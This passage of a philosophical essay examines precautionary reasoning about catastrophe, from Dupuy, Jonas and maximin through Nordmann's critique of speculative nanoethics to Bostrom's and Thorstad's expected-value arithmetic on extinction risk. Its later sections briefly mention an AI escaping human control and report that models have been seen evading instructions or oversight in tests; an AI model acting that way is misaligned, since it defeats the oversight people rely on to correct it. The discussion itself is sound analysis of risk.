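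Dupuy supports this with an unusual theory of time, which he calls "projected time." It has only one future, whereas we usually picture the future as a tree of possible courses and relax because some branches avoid the disaster. In projected time, the present and the future form a loop, because what people do now depends on the future they expect and also produces that future. An expectation is stable only if people's reaction to it brings about what they expected.

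A warning that prevents a disaster makes its own forecast false. Suppose engineers announce that a chemical plant will explode on Friday, and the owners believe them and shut it down on Thursday. Nothing explodes, so the explosion was never part of the future, and the belief that it was fated was false. If that belief had been true, it would have saved nobody. Dupuy is aware of the problem and discusses the biblical prophet Jonah, who fled his mission because he foresaw that the people of Nineveh would repent and make his prophecy false. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, also quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists, which is that their blunder may be their merit when the disaster never arrives.

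Dupuy's solution draws on nuclear deterrence. He proposes that people hold an image of the future repellent and credible enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident". The possible accident gives the catastrophe a small weight in the fixed future, so people still have something to fear. Dupuy insists that this weight is not a probability. But a catastrophe that depends on an accident is not fated, and people who know this must again ask how much they should give up to avoid it.

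Enlightened doomsaying makes more sense as an exercise than as a belief. A planning team can imagine that its project has failed and work out why, without believing that failure is certain. The exercise may reveal dangers the team had overlooked, but it gives no reason to put those dangers ahead of others.

### Maximin and the unused vaccine

Jonas's rule resembles maximin, a general rule in decision theory for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike expected-value reasoning, maximin doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. This is an advantage when nobody knows the probabilities, but it can give absurd results when people do know them.

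Suppose health officials must decide whether to use a new vaccine during an epidemic. With invented figures, their choice looks like this:

| Option | Almost certain outcome | Worst outcome (one chance in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the vaccine | 10 deaths | 1,001 deaths |
| Do not use it | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |

The worst case with the vaccine is 1,001 deaths, and the worst case without it is 1,000. Under maximin, the officials should therefore withhold the vaccine. Withholding it would almost certainly lead to 990 more deaths, in order to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of one extra death.

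Jonas could answer that an epidemic of this size does not threaten humanity, so his rule does not apply. Restricting the rule to extinction avoids the absurd result, but if every option has some chance of ending in extinction, they all have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### A catastrophe on each side

The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 that arguing from a merely possible catastrophe can also count against the precaution meant to prevent it. He showed that any version of the precautionary principle combines a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about it and a remedy. In the version he called the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic and the knowledge is only that it might happen. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite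 loss. Critics of Pascal reply that there might instead be a god who punishes believers, and then the same reasoning supports not believing. Similarly, someone can nearly always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution itself would cause.

Suppose governments follow a rule that forbids any policy that might lead to human extinction, and must decide about advanced AI:

- If they permit it, a developer might build a system that escapes human control and kills everyone. The rule therefore forbids permission.
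- If they ban it, they might lose the only means of stopping some future pandemic, or drive the work into secret programmes that take less care. The rule therefore forbids a ban.

Partial restrictions carry some of both dangers, so the rule forbids them too. Jonas's exception for averting the greatest evil does not help, because both sides can claim to be averting it, as both sides could in the debate over famine relief.

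The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the precautionary principle in its strong form is paralysing, because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. In his view, advocates believe it gives guidance only because they look at some risks and not others. The dangers of a new technology are easier to picture than the people it would have saved. A country that bans a genetically modified crop, for instance, may avoid an ecological risk but prolong a vitamin deficiency.

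Sunstein accepted the weaker idea that governments may act before they have proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes roughly this idea from environmental law when it argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It traces the precautionary principle to declarations in 1972 and 1992 that were partly meant to protect human life, and finds similar concerns about AI today. The comparison supports taking the danger seriously before anyone has proved it, but it doesn't show which restriction would leave people safer.

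### When maximin is reasonable

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on climate change, answered the critics in 2006 by limiting where maximin applies. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call his paper "seminal" and report that philosophers increasingly favour a precautionary principle reserved for catastrophes. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to work out what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and added a fourth:

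1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. All the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

These conditions rule out maximin in the vaccine case, because the officials know the probabilities and care a great deal about saving 990 people. The 1974 ozone warning meets the conditions fairly well. The size of the damage was unknown but could have been unacceptable, spray cans were easy to give up, and chemists could test the mechanism.

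For advanced AI, the second condition is the hardest to agree on. A healthy person in a rich country may feel that life without more powerful AI is good enough, but someone with an incurable disease who hopes AI will help find a treatment has much more to lose from a ban. The condition also assumes that caution guarantees a tolerable minimum, which anyone who expects a ban to produce reckless secret programmes will deny.

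Gardiner uses his fourth condition to answer the objection from opposite catastrophes, because it lets people ignore disasters that are merely imagined. His position on this point is mainstream, unlike Jonas's. Hopster, writing on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on little except that a threat must be a realistic possibility. They still have to explain what makes a threat realistic and whether the standard should be lower for larger harms, as in the philosopher Huw Price's slogan "big bang, low bar".

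### Hansson's tests

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers the most practical suggestions for sorting serious possibilities from idle ones. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which say that we should not do A because it can lead to B, and B would be terrible. Some of these arguments are sound. For example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger when someone tells him to stop because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down, because he gains nothing worth having by firing and no comparable disaster could follow from not firing.

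Most decisions about technology are less one-sided. Hansson therefore proposes two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Could A also lead to something at least as good as B is bad, and no less plausible? Insect-sized flying robots might become weapons, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely.
- **Alternative causes.** Could B, or something equally bad, happen just as easily without A? Almost any action might set off a chain of events that ends in war, so the bare possibility of war is no reason against one action in particular.

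The tests apply equally to hopes. Supporters of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, have said it could make desalination cheap. Hansson replies that until someone can outline how it would do so, this hope is a reason to fund research in general, because the solution may come from another field.

This reply weakens one argument against banning AI. Someone who says that we may need AI to survive a pandemic has to explain why vaccines and surveillance developed without it would fail. The fear that AI will escape human control does better on the test of alternative causes, because it concerns systems that pursue goals on their own, which most technologies do not. The result on the test of alternative effects is open and depends on whether advanced AI is as likely to prevent a catastrophe of that size as to cause one.

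Hansson says that the phrase "no less plausible" does not reintroduce probabilities, because the condition also holds when nobody can tell which of two possibilities is more plausible. In that case they cancel out and the decision has to rest on something else. The tests can therefore rule out a bad argument without settling what to do. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), Hansson made them one stage of a longer procedure, which also involves evaluating each possibility scientifically and giving more weight to harms that are novel, have no limits in space or time, or disturb complex systems. In the final step, people look for a course of action that they could still defend in retrospect, however things turn out. This keeps what is useful in Dupuy's idea of looking back from the future, without requiring anyone to believe in fate.

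### Which worst cases science can establish

To apply any of these rules, people need a list of what could happen. The German philosopher Gregor Betz has studied how scientists can draw one up when they cannot assign probabilities, and found problems with the two obvious methods. If scientists list only outcomes they have shown to be consistent with everything they know, they leave out real dangers that nobody has yet modelled. They could instead list every outcome they have not ruled out, but the list would fill with wild speculation.

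The ozone case shows how much it matters which forecasts a government counts. Models had not predicted the Antarctic hole, so a government that planned only for the losses they predicted would not have prepared for it. But if it had planned for everything that chemists could not rule out, it would have had no clear limit on what to include.

Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, recommends that scientists distinguish possibilities they have verified from those they have only failed to refute, instead of calling them all "possible". Verification is difficult because climate models contain simplifications that their makers know to be false, and a result that follows from a false assumption may not be possible at all. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, warns that people both invent probabilities they can't justify and overlook possibilities that matter.

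By this standard, human extinction caused by AI is a possibility that no one has refuted or verified. Verifying it would take a detailed account of how it could happen, checked against what is known about computers, institutions and human survival. The same is true of the claim, made by opponents of a ban, that a ban would lead to extinction, so both sides still have to verify their claims. The distinction also makes maximin harder to use. *What's the worst case?* (2010), another of Betz's papers, concludes that finer grades of possibility call the standard decision rules into question. Someone told to avoid the worst case must first decide whether that means the worst that scientists have verified or the worst that they cannot exclude, and maximin doesn't specify which.

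## Nanotechnology and the critique of speculative ethics

In the early 2000s, the worst case people associated with nanotechnology was "grey goo", in which microscopic machines that could copy themselves would escape from a laboratory and consume every living thing. Scientists had neither verified this scenario nor ruled it out. Ethicists began writing about it, and about the immortal or mentally enhanced people the same technology might produce, when the products on sale were things like sun cream and stain-resistant trousers. In 2007 the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that these ethicists were spending their effort on futures nobody had good reason to expect. He called this "speculative ethics", and critics now make much the same objection to warnings about AI.

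### How grey goo took hold

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build products, including other assemblers, atom by atom. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. Drexler calculated that the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw material long before. As with the famine forecasts, the arithmetic of doubling was sound, but it was doubtful whether anyone could build the first machine and whether it could get enough energy and material outside a laboratory.

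*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the danger to a much larger public. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay in the magazine *Wired*. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines posed a danger that bombs did not, because they could copy themselves. They would also need no rare materials or large factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could use them to kill on a huge scale. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", and that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He proposed that scientists give up research in the most dangerous areas.

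Joy writes in his essay that physicists had once convinced him nanotechnology might never work. He changed his mind and came to forecast assemblers after the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him, in the summer of 1999, that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. But a molecular circuit cannot build anything, and 2020 passed without an assembler. Readers may have trusted Joy on chemistry because he had inside knowledge of computers. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work, because their "fingers" would be made of atoms and therefore too thick and sticky to place other atoms precisely.

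Drexler never accepted Smalley's argument, but he did withdraw the warning. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had concluded that factories that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. He now pictured a desktop machine about as mobile as a printer. He said he had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared that the promised benefits would make people overlook the risks, and he regretted giving it such a catchy name. He thought the real danger was deliberate use of the technology, especially by rival states. His argument about incentives is a good reason to doubt that industry would build a runaway replicator by accident, but a weaker reason to doubt that the malicious individuals Joy feared would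 build one, since they might want it because it was destructive.

A 2002 report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation gave ethicists another vision to discuss, in which technologies would converge to improve human performance. In 2003 Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research that required attention to ethical concerns, including AI that exceeds human capacity and the enhancement of human intelligence. The same year, three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science and that this gap could lead to a moratorium on new materials. Funding followed, and in *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports.

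The new field of nanoethics had little to study. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, compares it with bioethics, which began in earnest in the 1960s and could apply old methods to existing medical practices. Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, added that the boldest promoters of nanotechnology were often the first to ask for ethical debate. They had a reason to, since a philosopher who worries about a technology's power makes that power seem more credible.

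### The "if" that disappears

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized both opponents and supporters of human enhancement for relying on "if and then" arguments, in which a technology that is only a guess in the "if" clause becomes a reason to act now in the "then" clause.

One of his examples concerns research to stop people ageing:

1. If doctors could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might amount to murder.
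2. So anyone who questions research into immortality today is complicit in murder.

The first statement may well be true, but the second follows only if the research is also likely to succeed within some relevant time. Nordmann called skipping this premise "foreshortening the conditional". Supporters of a technology can do it to demand funding, and opponents to demand a ban, without showing that the technology will work.

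People often fill the gap by extrapolating a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, patients might communicate at roughly the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

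The forecast does not follow from the two figures. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, and eight bits a character, that is about 7,700 bits a minute.

| Year | Bits a minute if speed rises 20-fold every four years | Bits a minute if speed rises by 38 every four years |
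|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| 2006 | 40 | 40 |
| 2010 | 800 | 78 |
| 2014 | 16,000 | 116 |
| 2020 | 1.4 million | 173 |

If the speed had grown exponentially, patients would have overtaken natural speech in about 2013, whereas linear growth would have left them below four words a minute in 2020. Two measurements are not enough to establish which kind of growth to expect, and the date of 2020 must have come from some other assumption.

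Nordmann thought this reasoning was modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That trend lasted for decades partly because the industry used it as a plan and invested enough to meet it, which made the forecast partly self-fulfilling. No such plan existed for reading the brain. He also doubted that anyone had started toward a machine that understands thoughts. Patients were moving a cursor or choosing letters by concentrating, and getting better at that need not lead to such a machine.

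### Who has to prove what

Nordmann had a similar complaint about the burden of proof. He thought that people who say global warming threatens society have to produce evidence, while in debates on enhancement the people who declined to prepare for an unknown future had to justify themselves. His main example was the "reversal test", which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. They ask critics who think that raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. In their view, a critic who opposes both changes should explain why the present level is the best, and may otherwise just be attached to the way things are.

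Nordmann compared this to creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is unfair to the reversal test, which concerns whether greater intelligence would be good, not whether anyone can produce it. His complaint is justified only when an author requires critics to treat enhancement as imminent unless they can show it would be bad.

He also accused enthusiasts of confusing what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, with what people can technically build. Grey goo is an example. Drexler pointed out even in 2004 that physical law does not forbid runaway replicators, but that does not show that anyone can build them. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a physicist's account of a meeting with Nordmann, reports that Nordmann wanted an academy of sciences to assess whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. He also wanted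 historians and statisticians to examine the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology as a whole advances exponentially. A committee of the US National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do. Ethicists therefore had to decide how to treat a possibility that experts could not reliably assess.

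Nordmann also argued that talk of enhanced humans is unintelligible. He thought people cannot imagine being fundamentally different from what they are, so they treat a person as a list of functions and imagine each one improved, with a longer life or a faster memory. Even if this argument works against enhancement, it has no force against forecasts of catastrophe, because everyone understands what it would mean to be poisoned or killed.

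### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Nordmann's argument most relevant to setting priorities is that ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on incredible futures is taken from developments already under way. In 2007, he thought ethicists were neglecting one such development, deep-brain stimulation, in favour of imaginary mind-reading devices. Surgeons implant electrodes that send current into the brain, which relieves the tremors of Parkinson's disease but can also affect mood. Nordmann and Rip gave another example, the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

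In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors argued that raising a concern that proves irrelevant does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the value of the other work the same people could have done. They were right to count that work, but they gave only examples of neglected topics and did not show that ethicists would have worked on deep-brain stimulation if nobody had mentioned mind-reading. Researchers have since had to test the corresponding claim about AI with surveys and experiments.

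Nordmann accepted some forecasts. He contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. That forecast did not depend on any new invention or scientific breakthrough. He remarked that no one was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. The remark is now dated, because in 2023 Australia agreed to admit up to 280 people a year from Tuvalu, a Pacific country that rising seas may make uninhabitable. But the two governments followed the order Nordmann recommended, since they made this plan after decades of measurement.

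Nordmann proposed that ethicists stop asking what the future will bring and instead ask why we should now accept a given promise about it. They can answer that question with present evidence by finding out who is making the promise, whether it is credible, which recognised problem the technology would solve and what people would have to change. He even thought it unnecessary to rank scenarios by plausibility, because ethicists can identify the ones that matter by checking whether they guide currently funded research.

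### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. She agreed that ethicists should not waste their efforts, but denied that they could avoid waste by sticking to current or likely issues. She argued that a rule against speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, ethicists should concentrate on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable.

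On this view, an unlikely outcome can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. Roache criticised a version of the precautionary principle that counted only "credible" threats, because it would exclude some dangers that even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include. She also noted that people's judgements of how likely something is depend partly on whether they want it to happen. An ethicist may therefore dismiss a scenario as "incredible" partly because it is unwelcome.

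Roache's reply refutes the case for a strict ban on speculation, but applying her own standard still requires the facts that Nordmann asked for. Grey goo is about as bad as an outcome can be, so a list ordered by badness alone would put it at or near the top. Drexler moved it down on the engineering grounds that manufacturers would not need machines that copy themselves. A scenario's priority also depends, among other things, on how likely it is and whether work done now would help, and how speculative the scenario is affects both.

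A stronger argument for Roache's side concerns timing. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to change early in its development, when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology may have become too entrenched to change. One alternative to speculation, which Nordmann described as the virtue of patience, is for ethicists to wait until a problem presents itself. Waiting is riskier when a product cannot be withdrawn than when it can.

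Urueña agrees with many of Nordmann's warnings but thinks he understood anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Anticipation can also mean exploring several futures to see how much is still undecided, or examining a vision to see whose interests and assumptions it contains. Diane Michelfelder had similarly argued in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) that speculation, particularly about computing, can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Nordmann could accept much of this, since he had no objection to imaginary cases in philosophy as long as nobody mistook them for forecasts. Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, likewise holds that the quality of an ethical argument about the future depends on scrutiny of the assumptions behind it.

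### Nanoparticles, the problem that was already there

While ethicists debated replicators, toxicologists were studying a more ordinary danger. Very small particles can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same material. In 2007, Nordmann described their toxicity as the first genuine problem nanotechnology had presented after some years of waiting.

Later research supports his choice. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow fibres, into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly on evidence from rodents. The European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring partly made up of nanoparticles,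 from food in 2022 after its food safety agency said it could not rule out damage to DNA. British and Canadian regulators reviewed the evidence and kept the colouring legal.

These cases are not straightforward examples of present harm, though. Poland's team was testing a forecast based on the resemblance between nanotubes and asbestos, and had no group of sick workers to examine. Their work was useful because they could test the forecast before many people had been exposed. It was speculative in Roache's sense, and it met Nordmann's demand for a reality check.

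Fear of grey goo may not have drawn attention away from toxicity. In June 2003, weeks after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, the British government commissioned a study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The academies reported in 2004 that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and they recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. Public alarm about grey goo may have helped bring about the study that turned attention toward toxicity. This is one episode in one country, but it counts against the assumption that attention to a remote danger must reduce attention to a nearer one.

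### Brain implants in 2026

The forecast about brain–computer interfaces was wrong about the date. According to the 2025 review, the devices that restored communication before 2020 still relied on moving a cursor or clicking on letters. Communication became faster when researchers began decoding signals from the brain area that controls the face and mouth muscles. One team then reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000.

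A man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, has since used such a device at home for nearly two years. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, wrote almost two million words and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, about a third as fast as conversation, and judged 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct. By the conversion above, his speed is about 2,700 bits a minute, more than 60 times the figure for 2006.

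Other patients can now produce sound as well as text. In September 2026 the American company Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes work at the University of California, Davis, in which a trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS sang a scale.

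Nordmann was therefore right to reject the extrapolation. Progress came from a change of method that no one could have predicted by extending a curve drawn in 2006. He was also right to separate treatment from enhancement, since these devices restore an ability to people who have lost it and are slower than an ordinary voice. But he and Rip were too doubtful in 2009 when they suggested that the brain's tendency to reorganise itself made implants perform unpredictably. The man with ALS had reliable results for almost two years.

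Mind-reading also turned out to be less fanciful than they implied. The new devices decode attempted speech, which a patient produces on purpose. In 2025, however, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford found that words a person only imagines saying produce similar but weaker signals in the same area. They decoded some imagined sentences with up to 74% accuracy, and designed a mental password to keep a device from broadcasting words its user did not mean to say. Ethicists had discussed the privacy of thought in 2007, less than 20 years before engineers had to address it.

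Ethicists did take up deep-brain stimulation, Nordmann's example of a neglected present issue, and many wrote about its effects on personality and identity. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies to support those claims. Much of the ethical debate was speculative even though the treatment was already in use, so working on an existing technology does not guarantee that the harm under discussion exists.

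### Bostrom's passage and AI today

The last example in Nordmann's survey was about AI. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and concluded that the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years was important to consider. Nordmann called this prospect "incredible". He read Bostrom's argument as an inference from ignorance, in which people must take something seriously because no one can be sure it is impossible.

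Bostrom's view has held up much better. AI systems now prove mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also make elementary mistakes, so people disagree about whether to call them human-level. But 24 years remain until 2050, and a plan for that year that ignored the possibility of human-level AI would now rest on an incredible assumption.

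Nordmann's criticism of the reasoning is harder to dismiss. The passage he quoted contains no evidence about progress in AI. With a few words changed, it would have supported preparing for assemblers, which nobody has built. The same argument fits a forecast that has gone well and one that has gone badly, so an official cannot use it to decide which to believe. But Nordmann overstated Bostrom's claim. Bostrom did not say the two possibilities were equally likely, and asking people to consider something commits them to much less than asking them to put it first.

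An ethicist who strictly applied Nordmann's standards in 2007 would probably have ignored advanced AI, because the methods behind today's systems had not yet proved powerful. Researchers disagree about how much this would have mattered. Much of the early technical work on AI safety was about hypothetical machines with explicitly programmed goals, and it is disputed how far that work applies to systems trained on large amounts of text. Seth Lazar's anticipatory ethics is one attempt to begin ethical work early without relying on guesses, by concentrating on AI systems that could plausibly be built soon.

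Advanced AI now deserves attention by Nordmann's own test, because the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it and investors are paying them to do so. His replacement question applies to their promises as much as to the warnings. A company that argues regulators should leave it alone because AI will cure diseases is also treating a possibility as a certainty. But asking the question assumes that a society can decline a promise it finds unconvincing. A country that declines to build advanced AI may still have to live with systems that others build, so it has a reason to prepare for them anyway.

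The critique still applies to the later steps in an argument for catastrophe. One version holds that AI will surpass people at most work, that its developers will then lose control of it, and that this loss of control will kill everyone or nearly everyone. Evidence of progress towards the first step is abundant. For the second, researchers can observe models evading instructions or oversight in tests, but these failures fall far short of a permanent loss of control. The third step depends on what an AI beyond human control would do and how people would respond, and nobody has observed such a situation. A forecaster who cites rapid progress in AI has therefore supported only the first step and still has to argue for the other two.

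## Existential risk in philanthropy and the arithmetic of expected value

A forecaster who can't show that AI will kill everyone can still argue that even a small chance of it should take priority over other concerns, because so much would be lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in papers published in 2003 and 2013. He multiplied a very small probability by a very large number of people, most of whom do not exist yet. Some large donors now consider this argument when they choose between reducing the risk of extinction and saving children from malaria.

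### Counting people who might live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the nearby universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling there. Bostrom reached a far higher figure by assuming that later generations would run simulated minds on computers built with the molecular nanotechnology Drexler had described.

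Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom thought that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also thought that reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians.

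In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made the argument without space travel or simulated minds. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for 100 years:

- 10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives
- A cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point = 10⁻⁸
- 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

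David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* opens with this calculation, then examines how people have inflated the value of reducing the risk.

With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, expected-value reasoning leads to nearly the same conclusion as Jonas's absolute ban on gambling with humanity's existence. Reducing extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point would count for more than saving everyone now on Earth.

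Bostrom's argument does not require extinction to be likely, but people who accept it often think it is. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance of one from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. In a 2024 talk he judged that the danger from climate change had fallen and that from nuclear war had risen, but gave no new total. Thorstad collects similar estimates in *High risk, low reward*. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, and the median participant at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave humanity a 19% chance of extinction by then. These are all personal judgements, and researchers dispute whether anyone can know such probabilities.

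### A billion dollars for nets or for preventing extinction

Suppose a hypothetical programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. If the 10¹⁶ people who might live later also count, it would save an expected 100 billion lives, at one cent each.

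Bed nets that protect against malaria are a good comparison because many trials have tested them. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026), a large American funder, announced a $276 million grant for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, paid part of the cost and expects the grant to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for the four leading programmes.

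The cost of saving a life by preventing extinction depends on how much the $1 billion reduces the risk:

| Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Cost per life, counting people now alive | Cost per life, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $125 | $0.0001 |
| 0.001 | $12,500 | $0.01 |
| 0.00001 | $1.25 million | $1 |
| 0.0000001 | $125 million | $100 |

Spending $1 billion on nets at $4,100 a life would save about 240,000 people. To match that, the programme would have to cut the risk by about 0.003 percentage points if only living people count, or by one in 40 billion if future people count too. The nets mostly save children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If each child gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, as Bostrom assumed, the break-even figure for living people rises to about 0.0045 percentage points.

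If only living people count, the ranking depends on how much the programme cuts the risk, and a programme four or five times as effective as the imaginary one would beat the nets. If future people also count, the imaginary programme could be 400,000 times less effective and still beat them. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the number of future people, so a donor could badly misjudge the programme's effectiveness without changing the ranking.

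The cost of saving a life with an ordinary health programme is uncertain too. Trials found that vitamin A supplements reduced deaths among young children by 19% on average, but GiveWell now expects reductions of 1% to 11% in the places it has modelled. An error like that can make each life several times more expensive to save, or nearly 20 times at the extreme. But no trial can measure a change in the risk of extinction, so a guess about the size of that change could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

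The programme could also increase the risk, and multiplying by 10¹⁶ enlarges a possible harm as much as a possible benefit. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board, hoping to influence how the laboratory handled safety. People still disagree about whether supporting OpenAI made AI safer or helped start a race.

### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

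Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ assumes that people who avoid extinction now will have descendants for a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks what happens if the danger continues. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Someone then cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, so that f = 0.1 means a cut of a tenth. The value of doing so follows in three steps:

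1. The chance of surviving this century was 1 − r and is now 1 − (1 − f)r, so it has risen by fr.
2. Surviving this century secures its value, v, and a chance of each later one. The total is v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v/r.
3. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity probably won't last long afterwards, and the two effects balance exactly. The cut is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's value.

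If we instead compare cuts of a fixed number of percentage points, each cut is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. A frightening forecast therefore weakens the case that prevention has astronomical value, unless we expect the danger to pass.

The model also changes the comparison with bed nets. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, including this one, if it survives this century. With ten billion lives per century, the total is 50 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. The imaginary $1 billion programme would then save 500,000 people in expectation, at $2,000 each. That is about half the cost of saving a life with nets, but a modest mistake about the programme's effect would reverse the ranking. Expecting humanity to survive for a billion years requires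 assuming a risk of only about one in ten million per century.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to Bostrom, such as that future centuries will be worth more than this one because they will have more people or better lives. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v, and if it grows with the square of that number, 4.5v. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which no known policy could do, would be worth about 0.56v. These benefits are large, since v is the value of a whole century of human life, but they are not astronomical.

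### The time of perils

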